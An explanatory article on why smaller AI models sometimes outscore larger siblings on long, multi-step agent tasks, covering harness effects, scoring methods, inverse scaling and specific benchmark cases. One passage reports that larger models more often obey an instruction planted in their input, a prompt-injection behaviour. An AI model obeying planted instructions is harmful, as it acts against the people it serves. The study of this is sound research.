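# When smaller AI models beat larger siblings on long, multi-step tasks

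## Model families, long tasks and inverse scaling

A large language model is an AI system that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time by predicting what comes next. Its size is the number of parameters, or numerical weights, that training adjusts. Developers usually release models in families that share a brand but differ in price and speed, and buyers expect the most expensive model to perform best. It usually does, but on some tests that require a long chain of actions, such as finding and repairing a fault in a large program, a cheaper model has scored higher than a more expensive one in the same family. The usual explanations are that larger models plan too much, commit too strongly to ambitious strategies, or lose track of where a task stands. Other possible explanations include differences in training, faulty tests and luck. This matters for safety as well as purchasing,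 because a developer that tests small models to forecast what large ones can do relies on ability rising with size.

### Families, tiers and undisclosed sizes

Siblings are models from the same developer, family and generation that differ in size or product tier. A reversal occurs when a smaller sibling scores higher than a larger one on the same test. Anthropic's *Models overview* for November 2026 lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, Opus 5.5 at $4, Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and Haiku 5.5 from $0.10. OpenAI's tiers are Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna, and Google's are Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite.

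It is hard to verify which models are "smaller" because none of these three companies publishes parameter counts for them. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, suggests a commercial motive. Size largely determines the computing power and memory a model needs, so a published count would let outsiders work out what the developer pays to run it. Developers also rarely disclose the computing power used in training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only two of 14 companies, IBM and Writer, disclosed this figure for their final training run.

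Outsiders therefore fall back on price as a rough guide to size. Bigger models cost more to run, but other factors also affect price. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra at standard speed and $24 at "Ultrafast" speed, according to its *Flagship models* price list. Anthropic cut the price of its top tier from $10 to $8 in its *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement, but outsiders can't tell from that whether the model shrank. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) reports that size estimates based on price and speed are uncertain by a factor of two or more. Li also found that when GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro both answered an obscure factual question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time. The median for models from different companies was zero. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro are most likely one set of weights sold as two products, in which case a performance gap between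 them would not be due to size.

Tier is still reasonable evidence of which sibling is larger. Nikolić asked models for the next word in passages from 37 famous texts, reasoning that larger models memorise more of them, and calibrated the results on models of known size. The method yields lower bounds of 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Sonnet 4.6 and 49 billion for Haiku 4.5, and of 111 billion for GPT-5.4, 12 billion for its mini version and 2 billion for nano. Within each generation the bounds followed the developer's own ranking, which the method did not use. The bounds are poor evidence of how much siblings differ in size. The largest reference model had 405 billion parameters, so the method could hardly separate Opus from Sonnet, and Li's estimate for OpenAI's mini model is 137 billion, more than ten times Nikolić's bound. Nikolić had to leave out Google's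 Pro models. For Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, a pair with a recorded reversal, the only evidence on size is the tier names and Google's advertising of Flash as "rivaling larger models".

Even a published size can be ambiguous. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token through only a few of them. It therefore has both a total parameter count and an active count, which covers only the parameters used for any one token. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has 122 billion total parameters and 10 billion active ones, while Qwen3.5-27B is dense. The mixture-of-experts model is more than four times larger by total parameters but almost three times smaller by active parameters. Li's results favour the total count, which explained 67% of the variance in factual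 recall across 41 mixture-of-experts models, against 41% for the active count. But Li measured recall of stored facts, and computation per token could well matter more for multi-step tasks. Total parameters are the sensible default, provided that anyone who reports a smaller model beating a larger one in such a pair states which count they used to compare sizes.

### Agents, harnesses and scores

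An agent is a model that runs in a loop, calling tools and acting on the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where the harness is the code around the model. At each turn, the harness assembles a prompt from the task description, standing instructions, a list of tools and a record of the run so far. It then parses the text the model returns, carries out any tool call in it, such as a search or a file edit, and adds the result to the record. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or the run reaches a limit on steps or tokens. The record grows with every turn, but the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, stays the same size. On a long run, the harness therefore has to drop earlier material or replace it with a summary, a step known as compaction.

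Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the loop down as a control system. If s_t is the full state of the run at step t, the model draws its next action from a distribution

a_t ~ π(· | c(s_t)),

where π is the model and c is the harness's rule for turning the state into a prompt. The model has access only to c(s_t), never to s_t. So when an agent repeats a step that it took an hour earlier, the fault may lie in π, or c may have thrown the relevant line away, and the final score does not separate the two. The problem is worst on long-horizon tasks, those that need many dependent steps, because there the harness has the most occasions to lose something.

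The scoring method alone can also change which of two models ranks higher. Most agent benchmarks check the end state automatically, for instance by running a program's tests, and the main score they report is usually pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt. *Harness-Bench* (2026) gives partial credit for finished components, and *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports both the best of three runs and their average. Suppose one model always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100, and another has a 50% chance of solving each of the 100 on any attempt. The first model wins on pass@1, by 60% to 50%, but the second wins by 87.5% to 60% if one success in three attempts is enough.

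Zhang and colleagues argue that, among leading models on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice of model. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other in one standard harness. Moving one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, from that harness to Anthropic's own Claude Code raised its score from 45.9% to 55.4%. Adding a single search tool swapped the order of two other models. The argument covers only models of comparable ability, so the differences between them are small almost by definition, but siblings in neighbouring tiers are often that close.

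*PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office-style workflows across languages, has a starker case. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 on pass@1 in Claude Code but 0.698 in Codex, OpenAI's harness. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion total parameters, scored 0.793 in Claude Code, 13 points below Opus in the same harness. Comparing that score with Opus's Codex score would make the smaller model appear to win by almost ten points.

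Changing the harness does not always change the ranking. In *Beyond Final Scores*, which tests agents on AI research and development, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code kept the same order in all three harness settings, and no model's best-of-three score moved by more than 0.035. But there is no way to know in advance when a new harness will change the ranking. One remedy is to run every model in the same harness. Another, which takes more runs, is to test every model in several harnesses, as *When Agents Fail* (2026) does. Its summary across six benchmarks covers three models in four harnesses, with four repetitions of every task, for a total of 35,472 scheduled attempts.

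### Inverse and U-shaped scaling

The expectation that larger models do better has a quantitative basis. Training minimises loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and loss falls smoothly as models and their training data grow. Van Duijn and colleagues give the standard form, fitted on more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that would remain however large both became. The fitted values are E ≈ 1.69, A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. A larger N always lowers the loss if D is fixed, but a larger model trained on fewer tokens can have a higher loss than a smaller one. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and its Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, but the formula gives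 it a lower loss, about 1.94 compared with 1.99, because it was trained on more data.

Inverse scaling occurs when performance on a task falls as models get larger, even while their loss improves. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that researchers ran to collect examples. It drew 99 submissions over two rounds. The organisers tested the submissions on several series of models, including private ones that entrants could not tune their examples to, and hired people to confirm that the intended answers were right. Eleven tasks won third prizes. None qualified for a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, mostly because the entrants had not shown that the failures had serious consequences in practice. "Larger" in this work means more training compute, which usually but not always goes with more parameters.

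One winning task, hindsight neglect, tests whether a model can tell if a bet was a good decision. The prompt opens with ten solved examples in which people who took good bets won and people who took bad bets lost. In the final question, the outcome goes against the odds. David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of gaining $5, and he plays and gains $5. The expected value is 0.06 × 5 − 0.94 × 50 = −$46.70, so he made a bad decision. But the ten examples fit both "judge by the odds" and "judge by the result", and the second rule is easier. Small models answered at random, but at around 10^22 arithmetic operations of training, larger models picked up the easier rule and fell below chance.

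McKenzie and colleagues sort the eleven tasks by four suspected causes. They attribute the failures on hindsight neglect to misleading examples. In some other tasks, a memorised phrase overrides the instruction. When told to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", larger models more often favoured "fonder". Failures on one task seem to reflect human errors of logic in the training text. In the rest, the hard task resembles an easier one that the model may do instead, as when it completes "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog".

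Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the contest's eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. Performance on one improved steadily with size, and on the other six it was U-shaped, falling and then rising again. They speculate that small models can do neither the real task nor an easier distractor task, medium-sized models can do the distractor and so consistently give wrong answers, and the largest models can ignore it. Results on the hindsight neglect task fit this hypothesis. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again at GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% at GPT-4.

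The count of six is generous because, as McKenzie and colleagues point out, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on three of those tasks. There were also only four PaLM sizes, so the upturn in a U-shaped curve can depend on just one or two models. The reverse pattern also occurs. On a task that tests whether a model ignores an instruction planted in its input, performance first improved with scale and then worsened, as models became good enough at following instructions to follow the planted one. Non-monotonic scaling refers to any curve that changes direction at least once as size grows, including both of these shapes.

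These were single questions, put mostly to models without tools or an agent loop. They show that performance can fall with scale, but they offer no direct evidence about agents. When a benchmark table shows a smaller model beating its larger sibling, those two scores aren't enough to predict how the next larger model will do. Performance could be falling steadily, falling after a peak, or falling before a recovery. In the first two cases the next model should do worse, and in the third it may do better.

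### What counts as a reversal

Reports of small models beating large ones often compare models that differ in version as well as size. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after the more expensive Claude Fable 5, and the article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as better at many tasks. The difference could be due to size, but Opus 5 is also newer, and better training might explain all of it. Newer versions can also score lower. On Li's factual questions, Claude Opus fell from 73.5% at version 4.6 to 61.9% at version 4.8, which Li attributes mainly to more frequent refusals.

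Reasoning effort, the other substitute, is a setting that controls how much text a model writes to itself before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels for one model, from low to max. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. In Li's data, switching reasoning on helped in 18 of 30 cases but lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 11 points. These results matter to the claim that models overthink, but the parameters are identical at every setting, so a win for low effort over high is not a win for a small model over a large one. Effort becomes a rival explanation for a smaller model's win when its larger sibling ran at a higher setting.

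A reversal in the strict sense therefore requires two models from the same family and generation, attempting the same tasks in the same harness, with the same limits and, where possible, the same reasoning effort. The gap between their scores must also be larger than chance explains, which rules out differences of a few points on a benchmark of a hundred tasks. A comparison of GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6.2 Astra could qualify, but not one with the older GPT-6 Astra. Whether Anthropic's current models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, belong to the same generation is a matter of judgement.

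Even when a comparison meets the conditions, size may not be the cause of the difference in performance. Siblings can also differ in their training data and later tuning. Nikolić observes that without a parameter count, an outsider cannot tell whether an advantage comes from size, better data or better algorithms.

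## Recorded cases of a smaller sibling scoring higher

The best-known candidate for a reversal is Gemini 3 Flash, which Google released in December 2025, a month after Gemini 3 Pro. Google reported in its *Gemini 3 Flash* announcement that Flash scored 78% on SWE-bench Verified, higher than Pro. The benchmark has 500 real issues from open-source software projects, and for each one the agent must write a patch that passes a set of unit tests. Logan Kilpatrick (2025) wrote in *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you* that Flash costs less than a quarter as much as Pro.

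### Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro

Two outside groups each ran both models in a common harness and got opposite orders. In December 2025, Flash led by 57.6% to 56.5% on SWE-rebench (2026), a leaderboard that uses recent problems so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. The evaluation company Vals AI ran the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line, and Pro led by 76.4% to 75.0%, a difference of seven tasks (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Neither gap is big enough to rule out chance. The SWE-bench team's own run put Flash at 75.8% (Willison, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, 2026). The outside scores for Flash on SWE-bench Verified are therefore two or three points below Google's, a larger difference than either gap between the siblings.

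Vals AI also splits its results by how long each task would take a human engineer. Flash and Pro both solved 88% of the tasks that take under 15 minutes. Of the 42 tasks that take one to four hours, Pro solved 43% and Flash 38%. Pro's small lead on the longer tasks is the opposite of what we would expect if larger models were especially weak at them.

The usual explanation for Flash's good showing is the order in which Google trained the models. TBPN Digest's *Google's Logan Kilpatrick on Gemini 3 Flash* (2025) summarises a launch-day interview with Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind. According to the summary, Flash received about a month of post-training improvements that Google had not yet built into Pro when Pro shipped. In post-training, developers take a model that has learned to predict text and teach it to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems. Much of this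 is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Louie, in *TAI #184*, a newsletter from the same month, reported hints from the Gemini team that Flash had benefited from reinforcement-learning work completed too late for Pro. Both accounts are second-hand, and the example in the interview summary is ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, rather than a long agent task.

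In Cognitive Revolution's May 2026 interview *The Model Eats the Scaffolding*, Tulsee Doshi, who heads product for the Gemini models, said that Google brings sizes down with distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Doshi said Google also does the reverse, taking the Flash recipe and scaling it up to Pro. If improvements travel in both directions, whichever model finishes later can include work that its sibling lacks. That makes the December story plausible, though Doshi was describing general practice and not that particular gap.

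The size difference between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro is also uncertain. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes Flash as based on Pro and less capable overall. Google used that judgement to justify relying on Pro's safety results. bdtechtalks speculated in *What (I think) makes Gemini 3 Flash so good and fast* that Flash is itself a trillion-parameter model.

### The Gemini line through 2026

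Louie predicted that an update to Pro would put it back ahead of Flash, and it did when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. On SWE-rebench's problems from that month, 3.1 Pro scored 62.3% and Gemini 3 Flash 52.5%. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that 3.1 Pro beat 3 Flash by 70.3% to 58.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which sets tasks in a computer's command line, and by 78.2% to 62.0% on MCP Atlas, which tests workflows across several tools. 3.1 Pro also led by 13.5 to 8.2 on Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, which tests understanding of large codebases. These comparisons are weak evidence about size because they set a 3.1 model against a 3 model.

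In May 2026 the smaller model moved ahead again on agentic tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro by 76.2% to 70.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, by 83.6% to 78.2% on MCP Atlas and by 57.9% to 43.0% on Finance Agent v2, a test of financial analysis. Pro kept its lead on harder reasoning questions, including ARC-AGI-2 (77.1% to 72.1%). Because the two models came from different generations, these results don't establish that size helps with reasoning and hurts agent work. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* reported that 3.5 Pro was still in training when Google released 3.6 Flash in July. In Google's own comparisons, the newest model led on agentic coding each time, whether it was a Flash or a Pro.

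Flash models have also improved substantially without moving up a tier. 3.5 Flash scored 18 points higher than 3 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1, three times its lead over 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind describes 3.5 Flash as based on 3 Flash and refers readers to the older model's card for the architecture and training data. Better post-training is the simpler explanation for the gain, though some of it could come from a larger model.

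Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reports the most striking gap. On DeepSWE v1.1, which Google labels as long-horizon software engineering, 3.6 Flash scored 49%, 3.5 Flash 37% and 3.1 Pro 12%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a more conventional coding test, 3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro by less than one point. The two Flash models are in the same tier, but the newer one gained 12 points on DeepSWE and under four on SWE-Bench Pro, so a newer training recipe can by itself produce a much wider gap on long tasks. The 25-point lead of 3.5 Flash over 3.1 Pro on DeepSWE therefore may not mean that large models struggle with length.

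Some of Flash's leads also shrink in independent tests. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which covers the previous version of the benchmark, has 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro tied at 67.42% in the same harness. Although Flash is the cheaper tier, it used ten times as many tokens per task and cost more than twice as much to run, $1.19 to Pro's $0.52. In Princeton HAL's *Provider* comparison, 3.5 Flash led by three points on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, and trailed by 1.3 points on simulated airline customer service.

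Part of the disagreement comes from how Google assembled its table. According to Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 itself for the Flash models but took all other scores, including 3.1 Pro's, from a public leaderboard. By July, Google was listing 3.1 Pro at 73.8% instead of 70.3%, which removed more than half of 3.5 Flash's lead.

Google DeepMind's page for Gemini 4, Google's newest generation, compares two models, Carbon and Argon. Carbon leads on 15 of the 16 benchmarks with scores for both, but the names no longer indicate which model is larger, so it is hard to tell whether the smaller one did better.

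### Ministral and the AgentFloor benchmark

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026), a benchmark of tool use by small models, found a much bigger gap between siblings whose sizes are published. It tested 16 models with downloadable weights, from 0.27 billion to 32 billion parameters, and used GPT-5 as a reference. Its 30 tasks are split into six tiers of five, and each tier adds a new demand. The easiest tasks need no tools, while the hardest take roughly 8 to 12 tool calls and require the agent to plan under constraints that hold for the whole run. Even the hardest tasks are short compared with software repair on SWE-rebench, where DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged about 84 turns per problem.

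Karmakar and Chatterjee kept the harness simple so that differences would come from the models. Every model got the same system prompt and eight tools for querying a small made-up database, with no internet access. The researchers wrote each task in five wordings and ran each wording five times, for 125 runs per model in each tier. To pass, a run had to reach the right answer through the required sequence of tool calls, without forbidden behaviour such as inventing a tool.

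Mistral's Ministral-3 family entered with three sizes. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed.

| Tier | 3B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, no tools | 72 | 75 | 49 |
| One tool call | 88 | 84 | 24 |
| Chain of two calls | 56 | 84 | 28 |
| Choice based on an earlier result | 16 | 56 | 4 |
| Combining conflicting sources | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Planning under lasting constraints | 4 | 16 | 4 |
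| All tiers | 42.7 | 55.2 | 18.8 |

The 14B model scored lower than the 8B in every tier. It also scored lower than the 3B in every tier except the hardest, where they tied. This is a reversal by the strict test, and the overall gap of 36 points is far too large to be due to chance.

It is poor evidence that larger models struggle with long tasks, though, because the widest gap, 60 points, is on tasks that need a single tool call. An agent making only one call has little opportunity to over-plan, persist with a failing strategy or lose track of its progress. The gap narrows to 12 points in the hardest tier, mainly because the 8B model fails most of those tasks too.

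The scores in the hardest tier are also less precise than scores from 125 independent runs would be. Karmakar and Chatterjee set the models to pick the most likely token each time, so repeated runs of the same wording tend to give the same result. Of the 18 tier scores above, 16 are multiples of four, as they would be if each of the 25 wordings in a tier either always passed or always failed. If so, the 8B model's 16% against 4% in the hardest tier represents four wordings against one. The single-call result is 21 against six, which is still decisive. The 8B model was also sensitive to wording. On one of the hardest tasks, an explicit instruction to submit its decision raised its passes from none out of five to all five.

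Karmakar and Chatterjee list the 14B model's collapse among the results they do not fully understand. It is reasonable to suspect a fault in the setup. Another Mistral model, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2, passed 93% of runs with one tool call but only 16% with a chain of two. They think the format of its tool calls may not have matched what the serving software expected. Their harness counts a call only if it arrives in a dedicated field, so a correct call written as ordinary text scores zero. The same problem could have hurt the 14B model. It would not alone explain why that model also trailed by 26 points on tasks without tools, but a wrong prompt template or a badly compressed copy of the weights could lower both scores. Running the 14B model with different serving software would be an easy way to check for a setup fault.

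In other families tested in the same harness, larger models scored higher overall. Qwen3 rose from 29.2% at 0.6 billion parameters to 48.0% at 14 billion and 48.1% at 32 billion, and Gemma 4 rose from 46.0% to 59.9% between its two sizes. The highest-scoring small model, the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, matched GPT-5 overall at about 60%. GPT-5's clearest advantage was in the hardest tier, where it passed 10% of runs and Gemma 4 passed none.

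### Other families in 2026

Smaller models rarely outscore larger siblings of the same generation in Vals AI's results for 88 combinations of model and harness on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's larger models scored higher in all three generations that Vals AI tested at more than one size. In the latest, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2%, Terra 95.4% and Luna 93.0%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4% and V4 Flash 88.8%. In Anthropic's 4.5 generation, Opus scored 76.4%, Sonnet 70.0% and Haiku 66.6%.

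The clearest exception is Inkling Small, which scored 82.2% against 77.6% for the larger Inkling, a gap of 23 tasks. Treating the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so the 4.6-point gap is suggestive but not conclusive. Inkling Small scored higher on tasks under 15 minutes (94% to 86%) and on those between 15 minutes and an hour (80% to 75%), but the larger model scored higher on the 42 tasks lasting one to four hours (57% to 43%). If the reversal is real, it comes from the shorter tasks. Vals AI ran each model at its provider's default settings, so a difference in reasoning effort may also have contributed.

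Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% and the older, more expensive Fable 5 scored 95.0%, an apparent reversal. In the next releases, Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.1 on all 13 benchmarks with scores for both in Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 table, though Opus has the higher version number.

There are two more possible cases among Alibaba's Qwen models. On SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI lists Qwen 3.8 27B at 86.0% and the flagship Qwen 3.8 Max at 85.6%. The difference is two tasks, so the result is effectively a tie, but it is still surprising that a 27-billion-parameter model matched the flagship. One possible reason is that the benchmark has become too easy to separate them. Vals AI stopped running it on new models because scores had saturated.

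In the other Qwen case, which model is smaller depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. On SWE-rebench's February problems, the dense Qwen3.5-27B scored 58.9%, and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 53.7%. The higher-scoring model has fewer total parameters but nine times as many active ones (27 billion to 3 billion). The family's largest model, with 397 billion total parameters and 17 billion active, scored 59.9%. Across the three models, scores dip and then recover as total size increases, but rise and then level off as active size increases. With only three models and 57 problems, the results are weak evidence for either pattern.

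SWE-rebench also includes a pair of models whose order depends on the scoring method. Mistral's Devstral 2, with 123 billion parameters, solved 48.8% of problems on average, compared with 38.9% for the 24-billion-parameter Devstral Small 2. The smaller model was much less reliable, but it solved more of the problems at least once in five attempts (63.2%, compared with 59.6%), a difference of two problems.

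### Invoice processing

There is less evidence from business use. In *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, a 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, Rui Yang Teo reports a test of an agent system that investigates errors in supplier invoices. Teo and a co-author at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the system with a company that processes more than $75 billion in invoices a year. They ran four configurations on the same 44 invoices. The premium configuration resolved 91% without human help, a budget one resolved 95%, and a mid-tier one resolved 100%.

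Every failure occurred in detecting duplicates, which required the agent to weigh five competing rules. Teo argues that the strongest model deliberated too much and hedged on borderline matches that a more constrained model simply flagged. That fits the claim that capable models overthink, but the premium configuration failed on only four invoices and the mid-tier one on none. If the two were equally good, all four failures would fall on the premium side by chance about 6% of the time.

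Teo also describes the configurations by price tier, so the models compared may not have been siblings. Each configuration paired a reasoning model with a separate model for reading documents, and the pairing affected the results. When the team kept the premium reasoning model but gave it a cheaper document reader, the system used about 68% more computation per invoice, because the agent had to clean up messier text before starting the job. Teo's comparison is useful to a company choosing a system, but it doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

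### Specialised small agents

Some small models beat much larger ones because their developers trained them for particular kinds of work. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), by the Agents-A1 Team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents a mixture-of-experts agent with 35 billion parameters. On several benchmarks, including SEAL-0 (a search test) and FrontierScience-Olympiad, the agent outscored Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-pro, which the team describes as trillion-parameter models.

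The team built its training data from records of agents' work, which averaged 45,000 tokens each. The records include the evidence an agent found, the actions it took, the results of those actions and whether a checker approved the outcome. The team first fine-tuned one general model on records from every domain, then trained separate specialist teachers for areas such as search, science and tool calling. Finally, it distilled the teachers into a single student. The student generates its own attempt at a task, and training moves its token choices closer to those of the specialist for that domain.

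Agents-A1 shows that training on long tasks can make up for a large deficit in size, at least on the benchmarks its developers chose. It does not show that the larger models did worse because of their size, since they came from other companies with different data and goals and did not receive this training. It would be a reversal if the team applied its recipe to a model ten times the size and the result did worse than the 35-billion-parameter version. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* claims that the model outperforms most larger frontier models on DeepSWE, but that result does not show that size hurt the larger models either.

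If the account of Gemini 3 Flash's extra month is right, a milder version of this effect can also occur within a single model family.

### The cases compared

In the table, a positive gap means that the smaller or cheaper model scored higher. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Smaller and larger model | Test | Gap | Sizes published? | Suggested cause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, 3 Pro | SWE-rebench; SWE-bench Verified (Vals AI) | +1.1; −1.4 | No | Later post-training for Flash | Unproven; order changes with the test |
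| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Pro | DeepSWE v1.1 | +25 | No | Newer training | Crosses generations |
| Ministral-3 8B, 14B | AgentFloor | +36.4 | Yes | None established; possibly a setup fault | Reversal, but not due to task length |
| Inkling Small, Inkling | SWE-bench Verified | +4.6 | Not used here; judged by name | None offered | Possible reversal, on shorter tasks only |
| Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 | SWE-bench Verified | +2.0 | No | Newer release | Not a clean sibling comparison |
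| Qwen 3.8 27B, Max | SWE-bench Verified | +0.4 | Smaller model only | Saturated benchmark | Tie |
| Qwen3.5-27B, 35B-A3B | SWE-rebench | +5.2 | Yes | More active parameters | Reversal by total count only |
| Mid-tier, premium invoice systems | 44 invoices | +9 | No | Too much deliberation | Too small; may not be siblings |
| Agents-A1, trillion-parameter models | Several agent and science tests | Varies | Yes | Specialised training | Not siblings |

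## How size normally affects long tasks, and what reverses it

Larger models should have their clearest advantage on long tasks, because small differences in reliability compound. Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, its step accuracy. If errors on different steps are independent and a single error ruins the task, the model completes N steps with probability p^N. Setting p^N equal to s and taking logarithms gives the length that the model can complete with probability s:

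H_s = ln(s) / ln(p)

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call H_s the horizon length and usually set s to 0.5. The table shows how quickly H_s grows.

| Step accuracy | Steps completed with 80% probability | Steps completed with 50% probability | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 7 | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 4 | 14 | 0.6% |
| 0.98 | 11 | 34 | 13% |
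| 0.99 | 22 | 69 | 37% |
| 0.995 | 45 | 138 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 223 | 693 | 90% |

Raising step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.91 adds less than one step to the 50% horizon, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the horizon. When step accuracy p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can finish. A model that scores 99.5% on single-step questions can therefore finish tasks about twice as long as a sibling that scores 99%.

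Real agents break both assumptions. They often notice and repair mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later ones. If a model with a step accuracy of 0.99 repaired that share of its errors, its effective error rate would fall from 1% to 0.43%, and its 50% horizon would rise from 69 steps to about 160, ignoring the steps spent on repairs. But one error can make the next more likely, and on some tests success falls faster than p^N.

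### Testing execution alone

Sinha and colleagues tested whether size still helps when a model is given the plan and all the knowledge it needs, and only has to carry out the steps. The knowledge was a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. The plan was a single word named on each turn, and the model had to look up the word's value, add it to a running total and report the new total. The researchers ran Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, 100 times each, and did not let the models write out any reasoning before answering.

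All the models except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but larger models lasted many more turns, and the gains showed no sign of tapering off over the sizes tested. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A constant step accuracy of about 95.5% would produce that result, but the turn-by-turn scores show that the model started well above that level and became less accurate as the run went on.

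The smaller models could already do every part of the task, so extra knowledge can't explain the larger models' advantage. When they had no total to carry forward, the smaller models were nearly perfect at looking up values and at adding two numbers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that large models may contain redundant internal circuits that average out each other's errors. The researchers tried to imitate this by taking a majority vote over many answers from Gemma 3 12B, but it helped only slightly.

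In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) found a less regular pattern with the same four Qwen3 sizes. The task was a 400-step ledger in which the model counted records, copied codes, added pairs of numbers and flagged duplicates. The median first mistake came at step 31.5 for the 4B model, 147.5 for the 8B, 173 for the 14B and 100.5 for the 32B. The 32B model's earlier first mistake is weak evidence of a reversal, because the medians come from ten runs per size and Serval warns that isolated one-letter slips largely determine when first mistakes occur. The 14B and 32B models both had lower error rates than the 8B at recognising duplicates, which requires memory of much earlier records.

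Both experiments fix the number of steps a model takes through a list of words or a ledger, so they measure how size affects step accuracy, but not whether larger models take longer paths. Path length matters in tasks like repairing software, where an agent decides how many files to read and how many tests to run.

### Self-conditioning

Accuracy could fall during a run because the context gets longer, or because it fills with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100.

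Even with a fully correct history, models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Larger models declined less, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect on turn 100 when their history was correct. But the more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and the largest models showed it too.

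A likely reason is that training teaches models to continue a text plausibly, and the most plausible continuation of a transcript full of errors contains more errors. Larger models are better at picking up patterns in their context, which usually helps but here could make them worse. Similarly, on the hindsight neglect task, larger models learned the wrong rule from misleading examples.

Thinking before acting removed the effect. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which reinforcement learning has trained to write out their reasoning before answering, were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Weaker remedies had mixed results:

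- Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not stop self-conditioning.
- Telling models to recheck their earlier totals helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner and accuracy then collapsed.
- Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only when those turns contain everything the model needs.

When Sinha and colleagues gave thinking models ten words per turn, the larger models again had longer horizons. Because current agents also usually think before they act, self-conditioning is a weak explanation for reversals among them, unless thinking protects against it less on messier tasks.

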